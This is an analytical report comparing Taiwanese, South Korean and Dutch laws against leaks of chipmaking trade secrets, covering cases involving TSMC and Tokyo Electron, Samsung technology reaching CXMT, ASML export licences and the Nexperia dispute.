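TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory for AI processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells EUV lithography machines. American sanctions can hurt a company that gains from a theft, but when an engineer photographs a process recipe in a Taiwanese factory, Taiwanese police usually have to catch the engineer. All three countries have tightened their laws since 2022. Taiwan and South Korea punish leaks of technologies on an official list, while the Netherlands relies on export licences and, since 2025, a broader espionage offence.

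### Taiwan's two offences

In May 2022 Taiwan's legislature added two offences to the National Security Act to protect trade secrets in "national core key technologies". The cabinet puts a technology on this list if its loss abroad would seriously damage the island's security, industry or economy. The offences cover a stolen file only if it concerns a listed technology and meets the ordinary definition of a trade secret.

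Article 3 of the Act sets out both offences (全國法規資料庫, *國家安全法*, 2022, official online text). Economic espionage means taking, using or leaking such a secret for a foreign state, China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile foreign force, or for an organisation that one of them set up or controls in practice. The overseas-use offence covers the same acts when the person intends to use the secret outside Taiwan, whoever they work for. Either offence can also apply to an engineer who obtained files lawfully but refuses to delete them when the owner asks.

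Economic espionage carries 5 to 12 years in prison, and the overseas-use offence carries 3 to 10. A court can also fine an individual up to NT$100 million (about $3 million) for espionage or NT$50 million for overseas use. If the offender gained more than the maximum fine, the court can set the fine at two to ten times the gain.

Taiwan borrowed the first offence from the United States and the second from South Korea, according to *營業秘密議題及相關國外法制研究* (劉, 2022), a study by a prosecutor in Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters. The prosecutor expected the second offence to cover cases in which nobody could prove a link to a foreign power. The study criticises American decisions that require a thief to have meant to benefit a government, not just to profit from the theft. Linwei Ding's acquittal four years later rested partly on that distinction.

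Neither offence took effect until the government published the list in December 2023 (Taipei Times, 2023). The first version named 22 technologies, including chipmaking at 14 nanometres and advanced packaging, as Wang reports in *NSTC lists 22 technologies key to security*. In November 2024 the council that maintains the list said it would add AI chip design and nine other items (Taipei Times, 2024).

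### The theft of TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets

The first convictions for overseas use involved a Japanese company. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had moved to the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a chip equipment maker whose main customers include TSMC. Tokyo Electron wanted TSMC to choose its machines for etching steps in the new 2-nanometre process. From 2023 to 2025, Chen repeatedly asked two former colleagues, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, for confidential information about those steps. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that Chen photographed and reproduced the material so that Tokyo Electron could improve its machines.

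TSMC noticed irregularities and reported them on 8 July 2025. Prosecutors detained the three men that month and charged them in August. They later found more TSMC secrets, about manufacturing below 14 nanometres, in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's storage. The discovery led them to charge Tokyo Electron Taiwan, another TSMC engineer named Chen Wei-chieh, and Lu Yi-yin, a Tokyo Electron employee who had deleted Chen Li-ming's pictures. When the pictures reappeared, Lu told her employer, which informed investigators.

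In April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. Prosecutors had asked for 14 years for Chen Li-ming, nine for Wu and seven for Ko. The Act allows a sentence below the three-year minimum, like Ko's, when a defendant confesses throughout. Lu received a suspended ten-month sentence.

The Supreme Court rejected the appeals of both Chens on 30 July 2026, while Lu's was still pending, according to *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (謝, 2026). The Act sends these cases straight to a specialised court at the level of an appeals court, so defendants can normally appeal only once. The main verdicts became final less than 13 months after TSMC's complaint, whereas the American case against Fujian Jinhua took more than five years to reach a verdict.

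Taiwanese prosecutors only had to show that Chen Li-ming intended to use listed secrets abroad, not that Japan's government was involved. The court found that he had acted "in pursuit of his personal job performance", according to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*. He would therefore have had a strong defence to a charge under section 1831, the American economic espionage offence.

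The court fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million, but suspended the fine on condition that the company pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. Under the Act, an employer is liable for an employee's theft at work unless its representative did everything possible to prevent it. Prosecutors said the company had failed to supervise Chen Li-ming properly. 劉 notes that American law is stricter on this point, because a company cannot escape liability simply by showing that the employee broke its rules. Tokyo Electron said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of a leak to third parties.

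The Hsinchu prosecutor had also pointed out that the overseas-use offence does not cover a foreign company that sets up a subsidiary in Taiwan and uses a stolen secret there without sending it abroad. This gap did not protect Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit, presumably because its parent develops etching machines in Japan. But it might protect a Chinese chip designer's Taipei office if its engineers used a stolen layout only there. Prosecutors would then have to prove a link to the Chinese state or charge ordinary trade secret theft, which carries at most five years in prison.

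### A first case involving China

In July 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors brought their first case over core technologies allegedly meant for China. They accuse a former TSMC deputy manager of copying 21 confidential documents (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). The case grew out of an investigation into an alleged spy network linked to the Chinese military and also involves a Chinese company that analyses semiconductor materials. Chen (2026) reports that four former employees were indicted, in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, whereas *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) mentions only one.

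If prosecutors can prove the military link, the facts would fit economic espionage. If they can prove only that the documents were going to a Chinese company, the overseas-use offence would still apply, with a maximum sentence only two years shorter. Taiwanese prosecutors therefore lose much less than American prosecutors when evidence of a state link is weak.

### Limits on travel, recruitment and investment

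The legislature also restricted travel to China by people whose work on listed core technologies receives substantial government funding. The restriction continues for three years after they leave that work. Taipei Times (2022) described it more broadly, as a ban on employees in key industries going to China without permission, but many TSMC engineers are not covered because the company pays for its own research.

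Chinese companies need a permit to do business in Taiwan, and some have hidden their ownership to recruit there. Bitmain, a Chinese chip designer, and an affiliate hired more than 100 people through unauthorised offices, offering at least twice their previous salaries. Prosecutors suspended the charges against the managers in return for payments of NT$300,000 each, less than many chip engineers earn in three months. In March 2022 investigators questioned nearly 60 people from eight companies with Chinese backing. Taiwan has since raised the maximum prison sentence for operating without a permit from one year to three.

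Taiwanese chipmakers also need approval to build a factory in China, and the factory must use a process at least a generation older than the one they use in Taiwan. That restriction resembles an export control because it applies to owners who want to move their own technology.

### South Korea's approval rule

South Korea passed its Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology in 2006. The industry ministry now designates more than 70 "national core technologies" in fields from shipbuilding to batteries. The chip technologies include the design and manufacture of DRAM at 30 nanometres and below.

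A company that wants to sell or license a core technology abroad needs the minister's approval if the state funded the research. Otherwise it must notify the ministry, which can still stop the transfer if it would seriously harm national security. Similar rules apply when a foreign investor wants to take over a company that holds such technology. The Act combines a licence requirement for owners with criminal penalties for thieves, which American law keeps in separate statutes.

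In South Korea, leaking a national core technology abroad carries at least three years in prison. An amendment that took effect in July 2025 raised the maximum fine from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won (about $4.5 million). It also lets prosecutors prove only that the defendant knew the technology would be used abroad, where previously they had to prove that this was the defendant's purpose. An engineer who knew what a new employer would do with the files can therefore no longer rely on having only wanted a better salary.

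South Korea also punishes people who plan or prepare a leak. Taiwan punishes attempts but has no separate offence for agreeing to steal, as 劉 points out. Korean police can therefore step in earlier, for example when a group has agreed which recipes to take but has not yet copied them.

### How Samsung's memory process reached CXMT

Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing its 18-nanometre DRAM process. The process leaked to the Chinese memory maker CXMT in 2016, according to 유 (2026), in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월*. CXMT was then a new company with funding from the city of Hefei, and it had never made a DRAM chip.

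Korean prosecutors charged ten people in December 2025. They said a Samsung employee had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand, which would not have set off the computer monitoring that catches downloads. They said the Chinese chipmaker CXMT then recruited more Samsung engineers, who adapted the recipe to its own machines, and that SK hynix technology had also reached CXMT through a supplier. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* reports that, according to a Korean court, "Project Hefei" took a 620-step recipe.

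Several people involved have described the theft. A former Samsung engineer named Jeon, who spent almost three decades at the company, testified about how CXMT used the leaked technology to skip years of research (TechSpot, *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology*). In September 2026 a convicted former department head admitted wrongdoing for the first time on appeal and said that CXMT's process was Samsung's (채, 2026, *100% 삼성 것*). A defendant seeking a shorter sentence has reason to say what the judges want to hear, but the admission also implicates the speaker in a very large theft.

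유 puts the damage to South Korea's economy at tens of trillions of won and CXMT's share of the world market at about 5 per cent. The damage figure may be too high, because it presumably assumes that CXMT would have sold far less without the theft. A company with state money and experienced recruits would probably have learned to make DRAM eventually, so the stolen recipe mainly saved it time.

Under South Korea's technology act, prosecutors could concentrate on what the defendants took and where it went. They didn't have to show that anyone meant to benefit Hefei or Beijing. The country's traditional espionage offence would have been little use, because at the time it covered only help for an enemy state, which in practice meant North Korea.

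In another case, the Seoul High Court in August 2026 upheld a much shorter sentence, 18 months, for a former employee of SK hynix's office in China. Evertiq's *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information* (2026) reports that the employee downloaded secret documents from the company's server and printed or photographed them. The documents concerned image sensors, the chips that record pictures in phone cameras. Wang (2026), in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*, adds that the employee leaked them while looking for work at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon.

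### Dutch licences for machines and servicing

The Dutch government controls lithography mainly by deciding where ASML may send its machines. EUV machines need a licence under the European Union's common export rules, and the government has not allowed one to go to China. In September 2023 it added national controls on ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which use light of a longer wavelength. It extended these controls a year later to two older models that had previously needed an American licence, and in April 2025 to some measuring and inspection equipment.

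The licence requirement also covers certain spare parts, software and technology, so the Dutch government can limit how ASML services machines it has already sold. A Chinese factory may own a scanner but still need ASML's parts and updates to keep it running accurately. Refusing those licences would reduce China's output sooner than blocking new machines, but ASML would lose service income, and its customers would have more reason to train their own technicians and buy Chinese parts.

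Dutch officials assess each application individually, and the regulation does not name China as a target. It applies whether the customer is state-owned or private. Anyone who deliberately exports without a licence faces up to six years in prison.

### The espionage law and the files sent to Russia

Until 2025 Dutch espionage law mainly protected state secrets, which do not include ASML's design files. Since 15 May 2025 it has also been a crime to pass on sensitive information or do other things for a foreign power while knowing that this endangers certain national interests. Those interests include advanced technology, vital infrastructure and the safety of individuals. The maximum sentence is eight years, or 12 in the most serious cases. The new law also increases penalties for some computer crimes committed for a foreign power.

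Two months later a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP to three years in prison. He had given a contact in Russia information about setting up a chip production line. Prosecutors had asked for four years. He had acted before the new offence existed, so they relied on European sanctions, which forbid giving Russia this kind of technical assistance.

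The sanctions made the case easier to prove because it was enough to show where the files went. The Netherlands has no comparable ban on technical help for China's chip industry as a whole. If the same engineer had sent the files to a private company in Shanghai, prosecutors would have had to show that he acted for the Chinese state, that the files contained technology requiring an export licence, or that he had broken ordinary trade secret law. The retired ASML engineers who reportedly helped build the EUV prototype in Shenzhen would be even harder to prosecute if they took only their experience.

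### Whether a list can replace proof of a state link

The table compares what prosecutors have to prove under each law.

| Offence | What the offender took or sent | Required link abroad | Must a foreign state be involved? | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economic espionage | Any trade secret | Intent or knowledge that a foreign state will benefit | Yes | Up to 15 years |
| Taiwan, economic espionage | Trade secret of a listed technology | Acting for a foreign power or an organisation it controls | Yes | 5 to 12 years |
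| Taiwan, overseas use | Trade secret of a listed technology | Intent to use it outside Taiwan | No | 3 to 10 years |
| South Korea, core technology | Listed technology | Knowledge that someone will use it abroad | No | At least 3 years |
| Netherlands, espionage | Information or other help that endangers advanced technology or another protected interest | Acting for a foreign power | Yes | Up to 8 years, or 12 in the gravest cases |
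| Netherlands, export offence | Listed goods, software or technology | Export without a licence | No | Up to 6 years |

As written, the laws of Taiwan and South Korea do not require proof of a benefit to a government. Under a law like Taiwan's overseas-use offence, Ding's intention to benefit his Chinese start-up would probably have been enough, provided that each file belonged to a listed technology. It would hardly have mattered that months passed between his copying the files and approaching state bodies.

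However, prosecutors have to prove that the stolen material is on the list. This is easy for a 2-nanometre recipe but harder for a scheduling program that helps AI chips work together, or for knowledge that improves both old and new processes. The government also has to list a technology before someone steals it, because a court cannot punish someone for taking a technology that was listed later.

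Because the overseas-use offence depends on where the know-how will be used, it also treats very different thieves alike, such as a Chinese agent and a salesman trying to win an order for a Japanese supplier. Judges can give the salesman a lighter sentence, but not below Taiwan's three-year minimum unless he confesses or another ground for leniency applies. Taiwan's combination of two offences seems better than either alone, since it reserves the heaviest penalties for people who work for a foreign power while still punishing other thieves.

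### Broad lists and the freedom to change jobs

Taiwan's list of protected technologies covers chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below, and the key gases, chemicals and equipment. This includes nearly everything that makes TSMC valuable, so an engineer there can assume that almost any confidential process document is covered. Employees of smaller suppliers may find it much harder to tell whether their work is on the list. In an editorial, Taipei Times (2022) considered the new laws necessary but warned they might restrict people and companies in science and technology.

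Taiwan's National Security Act also punishes some forms of treason less severely than economic espionage, as another Taipei Times editorial (2023) observed. Someone who leaks official secrets to China faces one to seven years in prison, while someone who leaks a listed company secret for China faces five to 12. It is hard to see why the least serious theft of a chip recipe should carry five times the minimum sentence of an official leak, even though the recipe may well be worth more to China than a routine government document.

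Courts have sometimes stopped engineers from changing jobs even when the new employer came from a friendly country. In 2024 a Seoul court barred a former SK hynix designer of high-bandwidth memory from working for the American company Micron until a two-year non-compete agreement expired, with a penalty of 10 million won for each day of violation. Taiwan's courts kept Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director, from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 Liang joined SMIC, China's largest foundry, and helped it make much more advanced chips. Such orders delay the loss of know-how, but they can't last for an engineer's whole career.

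If a law covers every foreign destination, companies can also use it against commercial rivals. In November 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors searched the homes of Lo Wei-jen, a retired TSMC executive who had joined Intel, on suspicion that he had broken the National Security Act. Intel rejected the allegations. TSMC had good reason to protect its secrets from a competitor, but Taiwan's security doesn't depend on keeping them from Intel as it does on keeping them from China.

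### Why sentences have stayed low

유 reports that 90 per cent of South Koreans favour tougher penalties, and contrasts a sentence of six years and four months in the CXMT affair with the enormous estimated damage.

Long prison terms were rare for years. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business association, counted 33 first-instance verdicts under the technology act in 2021. Courts acquitted 20 defendants and suspended the sentences of nine. The acquittals suggest that weak proof was at least as much of a problem as lenient judges. A higher maximum sentence does not help a prosecutor who cannot show that a technology was on the list or that a defendant meant it for use abroad. The 2025 change, which requires prosecutors to prove knowledge instead of purpose, may therefore matter more than the higher fines.

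South Korea also revised its sentencing guidelines in July 2024 and now recommends up to 18 years for the worst leaks of core technology. The CXMT trials are a poor test of the new penalties because much of the conduct took place years earlier. Taiwan's ten-year sentence for Chen Li-ming shows that courts can be severe, although Wu and Ko received a third or less of what prosecutors sought.

### American rules in allied countries

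The three governments see the threat differently. Taiwan regards China as a danger to its existence. South Korea worries more about losing its lead in memory chips, and Samsung and SK hynix both operate large factories in China. The Netherlands is concerned about Russian and Chinese espionage, but China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that year that the American-led restrictions were becoming harder to justify on national security grounds.

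Countries have traditionally coordinated export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members agree on common lists. Any member, including Russia, can block a change, and Taiwan is not a member. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands therefore negotiated separately over chipmaking machines and reached an understanding in early 2023. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls later that year. Stolen know-how is less useful to a Chinese factory if neither ASML nor Nikon can sell it the machines it needs.

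American rules can support these national laws. Taiwan's secrecy offences don't restrict the sale of finished chips, but the American foreign direct product rule can stop a Taiwanese foundry from making AI processors for Huawei. Taiwan strengthened its own controls in June 2025 by requiring exporters to get a licence before sending strategic goods to Huawei or SMIC.

The United States has also rewarded allies for writing comparable rules. When BIS extended its controls on foreign-made chip equipment in December 2024, it exempted machines shipped from Japan and the Netherlands but not those from South Korea or Taiwan. Dutch officials could therefore still decide on more of ASML's sales themselves, though partly because they had already accepted much of what the United States wanted.

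South Korea has had less room to decide for itself. The same American rules restrict sales of Korean high-bandwidth memory to China. Korea's own technology act protects the know-how but doesn't stop Samsung from selling the finished chips. In 2025 BIS also withdrew the open-ended permission that had let Samsung and SK hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese factories, and replaced it with annual licences. The companies would find it hard to plan a factory around year-long licences. If the factories fell behind, some of their experienced Chinese engineers might look for jobs at CXMT.

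The most serious dispute over the reach of American rules concerned Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. Its parent, Wingtech, was on the Entity List, and the American 50 percent rule of September 2025 would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia. The day after the rule was issued, the Dutch government took powers over important company decisions, citing concerns that technology and production could leave Europe. Court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch months earlier that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch minister denied acting under American pressure.

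China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and car factories in several countries ran short of chips. The Netherlands suspended its order in November 2025, about a week after the United States suspended the 50 percent rule. Nexperia's chips are too simple to run AI models, but Dutch ministers now know how quickly China can retaliate and would have to weigh that risk before refusing ASML a licence to service machines in China.
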